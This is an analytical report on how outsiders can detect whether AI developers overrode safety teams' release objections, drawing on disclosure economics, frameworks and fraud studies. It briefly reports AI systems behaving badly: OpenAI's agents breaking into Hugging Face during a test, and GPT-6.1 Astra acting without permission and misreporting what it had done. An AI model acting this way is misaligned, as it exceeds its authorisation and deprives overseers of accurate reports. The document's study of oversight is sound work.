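# How outsiders can learn whether an AI developer overrode its safety team's objections to a release

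## How a release decision is made and what counts as an overridden objection

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build general-purpose AI models and decide for themselves when each one is safe enough to release. Both employ people to look for dangers before release, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-protected computers, or whether it does things its user never authorised. Sometimes those people conclude that a model should not be released yet. An executive may agree or may release it anyway, and the company appears to have no general legal duty to tell the public about the disagreement.

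An outsider is anyone without a right to see a developer's internal records, such as a user, journalist, researcher, investor or legislator. Outsiders can learn about a release decision in four ways. They can read what the developer publishes, listen to employees who speak out, read the findings of independent auditors if the developer lets them in, or wait for a lawsuit to make internal documents public. The main published documents are the safety framework, which is the developer's policy on which risks it tests for, what safeguards those risks trigger and who decides on release, and the system card, a report on tests, risks and safeguards that comes out with a model. How much outsiders can learn from any of these sources depends on how the company makes the decision, because an objection can be raised, or dropped without notice, at several points in the process.

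### OpenAI: from test scores to an executive's decision

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 describes the testing stage most clearly. The company wrote it to meet California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Before a release, OpenAI runs evaluations that measure proxies for danger, and it sets score levels in advance that indicate a model may have reached a higher tier of risk. In cyber offence, a model reaches the top tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

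OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier through a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", not from test scores alone. It treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people may later find better ways to draw abilities out of it. A low score can help rule a tier out, but a high one doesn't prove that the model has reached it. Two competent people can therefore read the same results and disagree, which is presumably how many safety objections arise.

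Next, a cross-functional panel of OpenAI's leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), recommends what safeguards a release needs under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety framework. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that SAG can back deployment or ask for further evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions but, according to the company's description, does not have to approve every launch.

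OpenAI also commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk, after safeguards, exceeds an acceptable level. When it finds the remaining risk acceptable, it writes down why, drawing on the SAG's recommendations. Every release under this policy should therefore have a document justifying it, even if OpenAI overruled an objection, and that document might not mention the disagreement.

A tester's worry also has to go through her team and the SAG before an executive sees it. Her team may leave it out of its finding, or the SAG may hear it, disagree and recommend approval. Leadership could then fully follow the SAG's advice even though the person who knows the tests best still thinks the launch is a mistake.

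Parts of this picture may be out of date. The published Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In August, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company was revising the framework after OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. No finished replacement is known. There is also a dispute over whether the team responsible for the assessments still exists. Constantin reported in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) that, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI maintains that the team remains.

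The most recent description is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November 2026. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company adds that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the board committee. The word "may" could be loose drafting, but read literally, it leaves open which decisions reach the SAG.

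Outsiders know little about who is in the group. The framework did not name the group's members when it came out, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, a news report from April 2025. According to the same report, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair of the board committee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left it. Altman's departure at least separates the executive at the top of the release chain from the body that oversees him.

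### Anthropic: two people decide, and the board usually hears afterwards

Anthropic is more explicit about who decides. Version 3.4 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy's central document is the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Internal experts assess the risks and write a draft, and the company then asks staff to comment on weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. These two make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it.

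Only then do they send their decision, the report and the staff comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses part of the board. The board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report in only one case, when a major reason for going ahead is the argument that Anthropic's own models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already pose (Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis). In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy also allowed the trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

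For anyone trying to trace an objection, the staff comments are the most useful part of all this. If a safety researcher writes her objection into them, there is a record that it went to the chief executive, and later to the board. The weak point is timing. Risk Reports do not come out with each new model. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks, and the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions, but the comment round belongs to the periodic report. Anthropic does not spell out the same round for a launch that falls between two reports. (It does cover one neighbouring stage: Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August has a section on the review that comes before internal deployment.)

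### Overrides, bypasses and their lookalikes

A *safety objection* is a statement that the company should not release a model yet, or not on the proposed terms, made by someone whose job includes assessing the model's risks. An *override* occurs when someone with authority decides to release the model while a known safety objection is unresolved.

Suppose a tester finds, ten days before a launch, that she can get past a model's safeguards and obtain usable advice on growing a pathogen. She writes a memo saying the launch should wait until the safeguards hold. If the chief executive reads it and launches on schedule without fixing the safeguards, that is an override. If the company fixes the safeguards and she is satisfied after retesting them, it has met her objection, not overridden it.

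Now suppose that the launch team skips the required review, so that she never sees the model. That is a *bypass*, and for an outsider it is in some ways worse than an override, because there is no objection to find. Anyone who counted objections would score the release as clean. (One disputed case at OpenAI, over whether a release went through its safety board, has come up in litigation.)

A shortened test period is harder to classify. A company might give a tester two weeks instead of the ten she used to have. If she says this is too little time and the launch should wait, and the company launches anyway, it has overridden her objection. If she finds no problems and doesn't object, the release is less well tested, and perhaps reckless, but it is not an override. A company where staff have stopped asking for more time will therefore show fewer overrides than one where they still ask.

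The release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, shows how easily an outsider could mistake one of these for another. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two levels, which calls for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Two days later it released the model and wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions. On OpenAI's account, the framework worked as intended, because the finding triggered safeguards and the safeguards allowed the release. To an outsider, a launch so soon after an alarming finding may look like an override. It would be one if a member of the safety staff had thought those protections insufficient and said so, but an outsider cannot learn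 from the announcements whether anyone did.

### The four facts

To establish an override, then, an outsider needs four things:

1. **Someone made a safety objection.** A worrying test result isn't one, and neither is a question in a meeting or a general unease about the pace of releases. Someone has to have said that this model should not go out yet, or not on these terms.
2. **The objector was competent and informed.** Assessing risk was part of the job, and the person had seen the evidence that mattered, including the latest test results and the safeguards planned for launch. An engineer who objects to a version that the company has since fixed is sincere and out of date.
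3. **The decision-maker knew of it.** If the objection stopped at a team lead or at the advisory body, there may have been a serious failure, but the executive who approved the launch did not override anything.
4. **The release went ahead with the objection unresolved.** This requires knowing what happened between the objection and the launch, which is often the least visible stretch.

A company may consider an objection resolved once it has answered it, even if the objector thinks the answer is wrong. By that standard, almost no objection would count as overridden, because executives nearly always have some answer. It seems better to treat an objection as unresolved until the objector withdraws it or the company meets the condition the objector set. A stubborn employee could then keep an objection open forever, which is one reason the objector's competence belongs on the list.

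A record can also establish one of these facts without establishing the others. A memo can prove that an objection existed without showing whether the chief executive ever opened it. Minutes of a leadership meeting might show that executives discussed "concerns" but not whose they were or whether a later fix had dealt with them.

### Is an override a fault?

Overriding a safety objection is not necessarily wrong, because safety staff can overestimate or underestimate a risk. A tester may overrate a danger because she spends her days looking for it, or because she doesn't know that another team has already fixed the problem. Somebody has to weigh her view against the rest of the evidence and decide. OpenAI's framework states that leadership can reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). If leadership could never do so, the SAG would be the decision-maker, and the question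 would become when it could overrule the staff who advise it.

An executive can also be right to release a model even when the objector is right about it. Anthropic argues in the introduction to its policy that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others press on without them, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Its rules would require it to say publicly that it was relying on this reasoning. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes such a statement as a way to signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even if Anthropic proceeds.

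These points seem correct, but they concern whether a particular override was justified, and outsiders can't assess that for a decision they have never heard of. They need to know how often overrides happen and on what grounds. The fact that a tester had not seen the new safeguard is a much better reason to override an objection than a competitor's launch on Thursday. Every developer can also justify an override by pointing to careless rivals, which is a good reason to want that argument on the record each time a developer uses it.

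A count of overrides would mislead without the number of objections raised. Suppose developer A overrides two objections in a year and developer B overrides none. If A's staff raised forty objections and B's staff have given up raising them, A is probably the healthier company. Ideally, both numbers should be reported with a later judgment of who turned out to be right.

A more practical worry is that if any written objection might end up in a newspaper, staff may soften what they write and managers may prefer to discuss objections by phone. This risk is real, but it depends mostly on the form of disclosure, since a yearly figure exposes nobody in the way a leaked memo does. Developers also have some existing records to build on. OpenAI already documents why it accepts a model's remaining risk, and Anthropic already collects staff comments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*,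 published in September 2026, went further and argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that did not happen

On the same day, 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within the scope of its authorisation and on how it reported its work back to the user. In Jain's account to the BBC, which appears in The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, the model was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and sometimes acted on its own initiative without permission. (OpenAI also suspended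 the training of its most powerful models around then, but that followed an incident with a different model.)

Jain described a trade-off in which a model that keeps strictly to its instructions may also give up at the first obstacle, which Jain called laziness. GPT-6.1 Astra did better on laziness than earlier models, so somebody at OpenAI had to weigh that improvement against a deterioration, and the safety side prevailed.

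Outsiders can see that the model was not released. The specific reasons a named official gave on the record are also some evidence, because colleagues who knew them to be false could contradict them. Beyond that, outsiders have only OpenAI's word. CBS News and the BBC both got the account from Jain, so their reports do not corroborate each other. Outsiders cannot tell from the statements whether anyone made a formal objection, what the SAG recommended, or whether leadership had first wanted to launch. OpenAI might not have volunteered the story, since the Wall Street Journal reported it first. The Korea Times' word "scrapped" may be too strong, because in its November post OpenAI cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding a model back when it needs more time to meet the company's safety standards.

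The case is also a fairly easy test of whether safety staff can stop a launch. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so the developer had some commercial reason to stop the release too. A harder test would be an objection to a model that customers would love, over a risk that falls on third parties. A developer also has far more reason to talk about a release it stopped than about an objection it overruled, so readers could infer almost nothing about the number of overrides from even a long list of cases like this one.

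The outside assessors whom OpenAI has since let in may not fill the gap. In mid-November the company signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine how models behave in training and internal use and whether safeguards catch misbehaviour. The September decision is not obviously within their remit. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who objected that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages, where an argument over a launch would probably leave traces. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to staff whom it has not approved in advance. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger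 thezvi, reproduces terms under which Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to attest, but telling an assessor about an overridden objection would not by itself make the objection public.

### Who could force an answer

Compelled disclosure is information that a developer hands over because a law, regulator, legislature or court requires it. Regulators can demand documents on matters they oversee, and legislative committees can issue subpoenas. During the discovery stage of a lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant documents and answer questions under oath.

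States are already using several of these powers against OpenAI. California sued the company in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that some 80 incidents showed a loss of control and that the company's internal culture puts growth ahead of safety. How OpenAI makes its release decisions seems relevant to the claim about its culture. Florida has also sued, and has asked for an injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without additional safeguards.

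The US Congress that convenes in January 2027 may add to this. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey predicts a huge number of subpoenas, but concrete plans are limited. Democrats and outside groups have signalled that their oversight agenda will include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build new models. Whether the House will set up a select panel on AI is undecided, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one. As of 1 December, nothing the roundup lists is aimed specifically at overruled safety staff. Incident reporting would miss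 most of those cases anyway, because a release can go ahead over an objection without causing an incident.

Compelled disclosure also usually comes after harm or scandal, covers one company at a time, and may produce information that stays confidential. The most important limit is that someone has to know enough to demand it. A committee chair who demands every internal objection to a particular model already suspects that there were some, and that suspicion has to come from what outsiders could learn before anyone was ordered to tell them.

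## What an outsider can infer from a statement, a leak or silence

Most releases give outsiders no reason to suspect that the developer overrode a safety objection. The developer publishes its documents, no employee complains in public, and nobody mentions an objection. Readers may take this silence to mean that nobody objected or that the company is hiding something. Economists have studied how to interpret silence since the early 1980s, mostly with sellers and share prices in mind, and their models help to show when each reading is reasonable.

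### Why silence could amount to a confession

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of closed boxes of apples. A box can hold anything from 0 to 100 apples, and buyers know the seller has counted them. Buyers can count the apples after the sale, so the seller can't lie on the label, but he can leave it vague or blank. Suppose he writes "at least six". If the box held seven, he would have written "at least seven" and charged more, so buyers conclude it holds exactly six. By the same reasoning, they take a blank label to mean an empty box. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so he may as well write the true number.

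Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gets the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. Economists call this result *unravelling*, because one seller after another finds that staying silent no longer helps.

*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford University slides by Smith, illustrates the process with students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent ones average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better to reveal theirs too. The remaining silent students then average 2.45, which gives those above 2.45 a reason to reveal their grades, and so on down to 2.0.

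If the grades were instead the number of safety objections left unresolved at launch, a developer with none would announce it, so that nobody mistook it for a developer with several. A developer with one minor objection would then admit to it for the same reason. Eventually only the developer with the worst record would keep quiet, and overrides would become public without any law requiring disclosure.

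Unravelling, in which readers take silence to mean the worst, depends on several conditions that safety objections mostly fail to meet. OpenAI's announcements of the GPT-6 Astra launch, for example, left open whether anyone on the safety staff had objected. It would be absurd to conclude from this that the company overrode about the worst objection imaginable.

### Which conditions fail

Grossman limits his argument to claims that a third party can easily check, such as the weight of a diamond. He contrasts this with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is hard to verify because "best" is too vague. "We left no safety objection unresolved" is closer to the doctor's claim, because someone checking it would have to search memos and messages, interview staff and settle what "unresolved" means. Milgrom points out that his own model requires even more, since the buyer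 must be able to verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". An outsider has no way to verify such a statement from an AI developer.

If buyers can't verify a claim, the seller can still offer a guarantee against some visible failure. A buyer may not be able to judge a car's build quality, but she can see whether it breaks down, and Grossman shows that a warranty against breakdowns can then replace a verified claim. Such a guarantee doesn't help much with overrides, because a release that went ahead over an objection may never cause visible harm, or may cause harm years later that nobody can trace to one launch.

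The result also requires disclosure to be free, and Smith shows how a cost changes it. In the simplest case, quality is uniform between 0 and 1, disclosure costs *c*, and firms with quality below some threshold *t* stay silent. A firm at the threshold gets *t* − *c* if it discloses and *t*/2, the average value of the silent firms, if it doesn't. These must be equal, so *t* = 2*c*, and a cost of 0.1 keeps the worst fifth of firms silent. An AI developer can easily publish a sentence, but explaining an objection may mean describing a hole in its safeguards. A company that reports "no objections" in March also draws attention to its silence if it reports nothing in June.

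An apple seller who leaves the quantity off the label loses money when buyers distrust the omission. An AI developer may lose few sales by staying silent about an objection, because its customers may not care much about a risk to third parties. The outsiders who do care may disagree about which answer is good. All buyers prefer more apples, but a report of no objections could come from a company with a safe model or from one whose staff are afraid to object.

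Readers also have limited attention. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts about a product. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer infers that the rest are no better than the worst fact he has heard. A system card is somewhat similar, since the developer chooses which results to present. But Milgrom's buyer knows how many facts there are in total, whereas someone reading a system card has no full list to compare it with and may never think to ask about objections.

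### When the developer may have nothing to disclose

The apple buyers also know that the seller has counted the apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt the business. One of his answers is that investors can't be sure the managers have it.

The model can be solved by hand. Let quality again be uniform between 0 and 1, with an average of 1/2. With probability *q*, a firm knows nothing about its own quality and cannot prove its ignorance. Otherwise it knows its quality and can either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. Let *t* be the value that outsiders place on a silent firm. An informed firm reveals its quality only if it is above *t*, so *t* is also the threshold for silence.

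The silent firms are a mixture. Uninformed firms make up a share *q* of all firms and have an average quality of 1/2. Informed firms with bad news make up a share (1 − *q*)*t* and have an average quality of *t*/2. Outsiders who reason correctly value silence at the average across both groups:

*t* = [*q* × 1/2 + (1 − *q*)*t* × *t*/2] ÷ [*q* + (1 − *q*)*t*]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives *t*² = *q*(1 − *t*)². Taking square roots gives *t* = √*q* × (1 − *t*), and therefore:

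*t* = √*q* / (1 + √*q*)

With *q* = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. A quarter of all firms are silent because they know nothing, and their average quality is 1/2. Another quarter (a third of the informed three-quarters) are silent because their news is bad, and their average quality is 1/6. The two groups are the same size, so the average quality of silent firms is 1/3, which matches the threshold. An outsider should therefore think a silent firm is as likely to know nothing as to be hiding bad news.

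By the same algebra, the share of firms that stay silent is √*q*, and the share of silent firms that are hiding bad news is 1 − √*q*.

| Chance that a firm is uninformed (*q*) | Threshold for silence (*t*) | Share of firms that are silent | Share of silent firms hiding bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 64% | 0.44 | 80% | 20% |
| 81% | 0.47 | 90% | 10% |

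If *q* is zero, the threshold is also zero and silence unravels as before. A 1% chance of ignorance is enough to let the worst 9% of informed firms hide, although nearly every silent firm would still be hiding what it knows.

These models describe firms and their investors, so applying them to safety objections is an extrapolation. Here "quality" would be how favorably the safety staff judge a release, and an "uninformed" developer would be one with no record of their judgment. In Dye's model a firm is uninformed by chance, but an AI developer can choose to be uninformed by never asking its safety staff to write down whether they object to a launch. Outsiders then have to allow that it may have nothing to disclose, and its silence looks innocent. Silence looks bad when outsiders know that the developer asks before every launch.

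Anthropic collects staff comments on its periodic Risk Reports, so outsiders have more reason to infer something from its silence about those comments than from the silence of a company that never collects any. This gives companies a perverse incentive not to ask for comments, even though a careful company would ask.

Smith notes that the model also covers a manager who has information but cannot credibly convey it. An executive who hears an objection over the phone knows about it but has no document to show, and outsiders can't distinguish this from not knowing. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a similar case in which a seller's tests sometimes give inconclusive results. A seller with bad results keeps quiet, and buyers can't tell him apart from one whose results were inconclusive. Deciding whether an AI model has reached a risk tier takes a lot of judgment, so "we had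 no clear finding" will often be believable.

A large developer would have trouble seeming unaware of objections to a release, because it employs people to assess risks and presumably has some idea what they think. Smith has the same doubt about applying the model to earnings forecasts, since it is hard to see how a firm could know nothing useful about its own earnings. So *q* is probably low for informal knowledge of objections, but it could be high for written records, which are what an outsider could eventually check.

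Making it public whether the information exists can weaken the incentive to withhold it. Dye finds in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. If this also holds for AI developers, a public rule that safety staff must record their objections would put some pressure on developers to disclose them, even if the records stayed confidential.

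### Putting numbers on a leak

So far the only sources of information have been the developer's statement or its silence. But someone else may talk. Suppose that 20% of releases involve an override. When there was an override, a report of one surfaces within a year 30% of the time. When there wasn't, a mistaken or malicious report surfaces 3% of the time. (All three numbers are invented.)

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 releases involve an override, and that 60 of those 200 lead to a report of it within a year. Suppose also that the other 800 lead to 24 false reports. Of the 84 reports, 60 are correct, so a report raises the probability of an override from 20% to about 71%. Of the 916 releases with no report, 140 involved an override, so a year of silence lowers the probability only to about 15%.

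Silence is weak evidence that no override happened, because most overrides never become public. It is even weaker soon after a launch. If reports arrive evenly over the year, a month without one lowers the probability of an override only slightly, to 19.6%.

Halving or doubling each input shows what the answers depend on:

| Input changed | Probability of an override after a report | Probability after a year of silence |
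|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 15% |
| Overrides in 10% of releases | 53% | 7% |
| Overrides in 40% of releases | 87% | 32% |
| 15% of overrides surface | 56% | 18% |
| 60% of overrides surface | 83% | 9% |
| False reports in 1.5% of other releases | 83% | 15% |
| False reports in 6% of other releases | 56% | 16% |

The starting estimate of how common overrides are matters most, especially after silence. An outsider who starts at 40% is still at 32% after a quiet year, while one who starts at 10% ends at 7%, so their estimates still differ by more than a factor of four. Silence is very informative only if nearly every override becomes public. If 90% did, a quiet year would lower the probability of an override from 20% to 2.5%.

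The false-report rate matters more than the table suggests, because it varies so much with the kind of report. A named employee who produces a memo is much less likely to be wrong than an anonymous post. If the false-report rate is 1%, a report raises the probability of an override to 88%, but if the rate is 10%, the probability rises only to 43%. These figures apply only to reports of an override in the strict sense, not to a leaked memo with a worrying test result.

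Additional reports strengthen the evidence if they are independent. In the original example, a report is ten times as likely when there was an override as when there wasn't. Two independent reports would therefore be a hundred times as likely, which would bring the probability of an override to 96%. If both journalists spoke to the same former employee, the second report adds almost nothing.

The developer's denial can go into the same calculation. Suppose that every developer that didn't override its safety team would deny having done so, and that nine in ten of those that did would also deny it. A denial then lowers the probability of an override from 20% to about 18%. A signed statement with a penalty for lying would lower it further, to the extent that fewer developers that had overridden their safety teams would sign.

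A company's response to a leak can reveal more than its denial. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Kwon (1988) considers managers who say nothing until investors learn bad news from elsewhere, and then disclose information showing that things aren't as bad as investors feared. The disclosure shows that the managers had been withholding the information. Similarly, a developer might answer a leak by publishing a detailed internal review of the objection. The review may well justify the release, but the company can no longer claim that it had nothing to disclose, and outsiders should be less forgiving of its silence next time.

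More leaks would not necessarily make developers more open. Schaefer (2022) adds leaks to Dye's model and finds that a higher chance of leaks may increase or reduce disclosure. Hiding becomes harder, but a firm that stays silent and escapes a leak looks better than before, so successful secrecy is more rewarding. The table above shows the same effect, since a quiet year is more reassuring when 60% of overrides surface than when 15% do. Schaefer also finds that managers who care about the long-term share price have less to fear from the market's reaction, because they can revise their decision to stay silent once something leaks. A developer could likewise withhold its explanation until a leak occurs.

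### How often corporate fraud comes to light

The 30% detection rate in the example is a guess, and nobody seems to have measured the rate for overridden safety objections. Corporate fraud is an appealing substitute because companies try to hide it, some insiders know about it, and researchers have measured how it comes to light.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, using news coverage to identify who first revealed each one. Of the cases not revealed by the companies' own governance, employees exposed 17%, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14.5%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US securities regulator, 7%.

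Dyck and colleagues credit each detection to whoever started the chain of events that exposed the fraud. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. They cannot rule out that employees secretly tipped off some of the other detectors, so their figure for detections by employees may be too low.

Financial rewards made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. US law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15 to 30% of the money recovered. In healthcare, where such rewards are more likely, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. But of the employees who gave their names, 82% alleged that they lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities changed significantly because they had spoken up.

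These percentages cover only frauds that somebody caught, so an outsider can't use them to estimate how likely a given fraud is to be caught. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that likelihood using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, new auditors, journalists and short sellers had strong reasons to look hard at Andersen's other clients. The study compares how often frauds that began before the scandal were then detected at those companies and at companies with other auditors.

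The method rests on two assumptions. One is that fraud had been equally common in both groups, which the researchers tested against several measures of misconduct. The other is that the extra scrutiny caught every fraud at Andersen's former clients. If, say, 3% of those clients and 1% of other companies turned out to have committed fraud, normal scrutiny must catch about a third. The study's best estimate is in fact 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The scrutiny probably missed some frauds, so Dyck and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound on detection. They also estimate that 10% of large listed companies commit fraud in an average year. ("Fraud" here means alleged fraud, since the cases settled before a court could rule on intent.)

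Using that interval in the example changes the results little. A report would raise the probability of an override to between 67% and 79%, and silence would lower it to between 16% and 12%. But there are good reasons to doubt that the rate applies to AI developers.

Fraud is illegal, while overriding a safety objection is often a legitimate decision, so an employee who hears of an override may see nothing to report. Informants in healthcare can receive a share of the money recovered, but there is no obvious equivalent for reporting an override. Fraud also tends to leave traces in accounts that auditors and short sellers examine, and they would have no reason to come across a tester's memo. Shareholders' lawyers look into companies after a sharp fall in the share price, which a release over an objection may not cause. These differences suggest that fewer than a third of overrides become public.

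Other differences could make an override more likely to become known. Journalists follow the leading AI developers closely, and in the fraud study the media's share of detections rose to almost a quarter when Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to bigger cases. Safety researchers may also care more about the risk they objected to than an accountant cares about a misstated balance sheet, and they may find it easier to get another job. It is hard to say how much these differences offset the others, but a range from 5% to 50% does not seem too wide.

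Repeating the Andersen study with AI developers is unlikely to narrow that range soon. OpenAI would be the obvious company to study, because it has faced far more scrutiny since its agents broke into Hugging Face. In principle, researchers could compare how many overrides from before the breach come to light at OpenAI and at its competitors. But Dyck and colleagues had hundreds of Andersen clients and well over a thousand other companies to compare. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and it would be hard to defend the assumption that they all overrode objections equally often before the breach.

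## What developers publish and promise about internal disagreement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks, but none appears to promise to tell the public when its safety staff objected to a release. Two of them promise to keep some internal record of what staff or advisers thought, which makes their silence about objections a little more informative.

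### Five frameworks compared

| Developer | Who decides on a release | What the company must record | Who receives the record | What the public sees of it | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the SAG | The SAG's decision and reasoning | Leadership; staff can request a summary | No duty to publish disagreement | Leadership, after SAG review |
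| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff comments on each Risk Report | Both deciders, then the board and the trust | The Risk Report, without a duty to include the comments | The board, on a proposal from the two deciders |
| Google DeepMind | An "appropriate" governance body | Nothing specific to dissent | Unspecified | No duty to publish disagreement | Google |
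| Meta | A leadership team | Nothing specific to dissent | Unspecified | No duty to publish disagreement | Meta |
| xAI | Unspecified | Nothing specific to dissent | Unspecified | No duty to publish disagreement | xAI |

(The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI reflect their 2025 frameworks, which the companies may have revised since.)

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 commits the company to documenting the reports that reach its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), along with the group's decision and its reasons. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with anything highly sensitive removed. If leadership launched a model against the SAG's advice, an employee could find out by comparing the summary with the launch. But if the SAG itself rejected a tester's objection, the summary might not mention it. OpenAI's board can reverse a release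 decision, but it would first have to learn that there was a reason to do so.

Google DeepMind's framework calls for a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable, once the model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. A governance body has to find the case adequate before general release. In February 2025 Google gave three internal councils as examples of such bodies but didn't make clear which would hear a particular objection. Meta's simpler framework lets a leadership team approve a model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. xAI assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers and lets staff report breaches of its framework anonymously, but it doesn't name the person who approves a launch.

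Anthropic's comment round, in which staff criticise a draft Risk Report before the chief executive sees it, is the strongest of the five provisions, but its results are hard to see from outside. Anthropic may use the comments to improve the report, so outsiders may be unable to tell that a successful objection was ever made, while an unsuccessful one goes privately to the board and the trust. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has a section in which Claude, the company's own AI model, reviews the risk assessment, but none of the chapter's main headings is for a staff review.

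Anthropic also investigates reports from staff that the company has broken the policy and updates the board on them every quarter. It may tell the public about a report that proves correct and involves a material safety risk. However, the policy gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final say, so a researcher who complained that they had overridden an objection would be reporting a decision the policy allows.

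### How the frameworks score on governance

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, measured twelve companies' frameworks against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from SaferAI, drew up 65 weighted criteria on how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. They scored every company on every criterion and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

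Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion. For governance alone, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%, which was the widest gap of the four areas. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk are still under development.

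On governance, only Anthropic described in detail something like a dedicated executive risk officer, who could take an objection to the company's top leaders. The median score on that criterion was zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on internal audit, meaning a team outside the normal chain of command that checks whether the company follows its own procedures. An internal auditor could pick ten launches, find the testers' memos and check whether each one reached the executive who approved the release. That would help establish two of the four facts an outsider needs: that the decision-maker knew of the objection and that it was still unresolved at launch.

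Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which left them room to choose, and that it was often unclear who could make or veto the final decision. An outsider can't accuse a company of ignoring its decision procedure if the procedure allows almost any decision.

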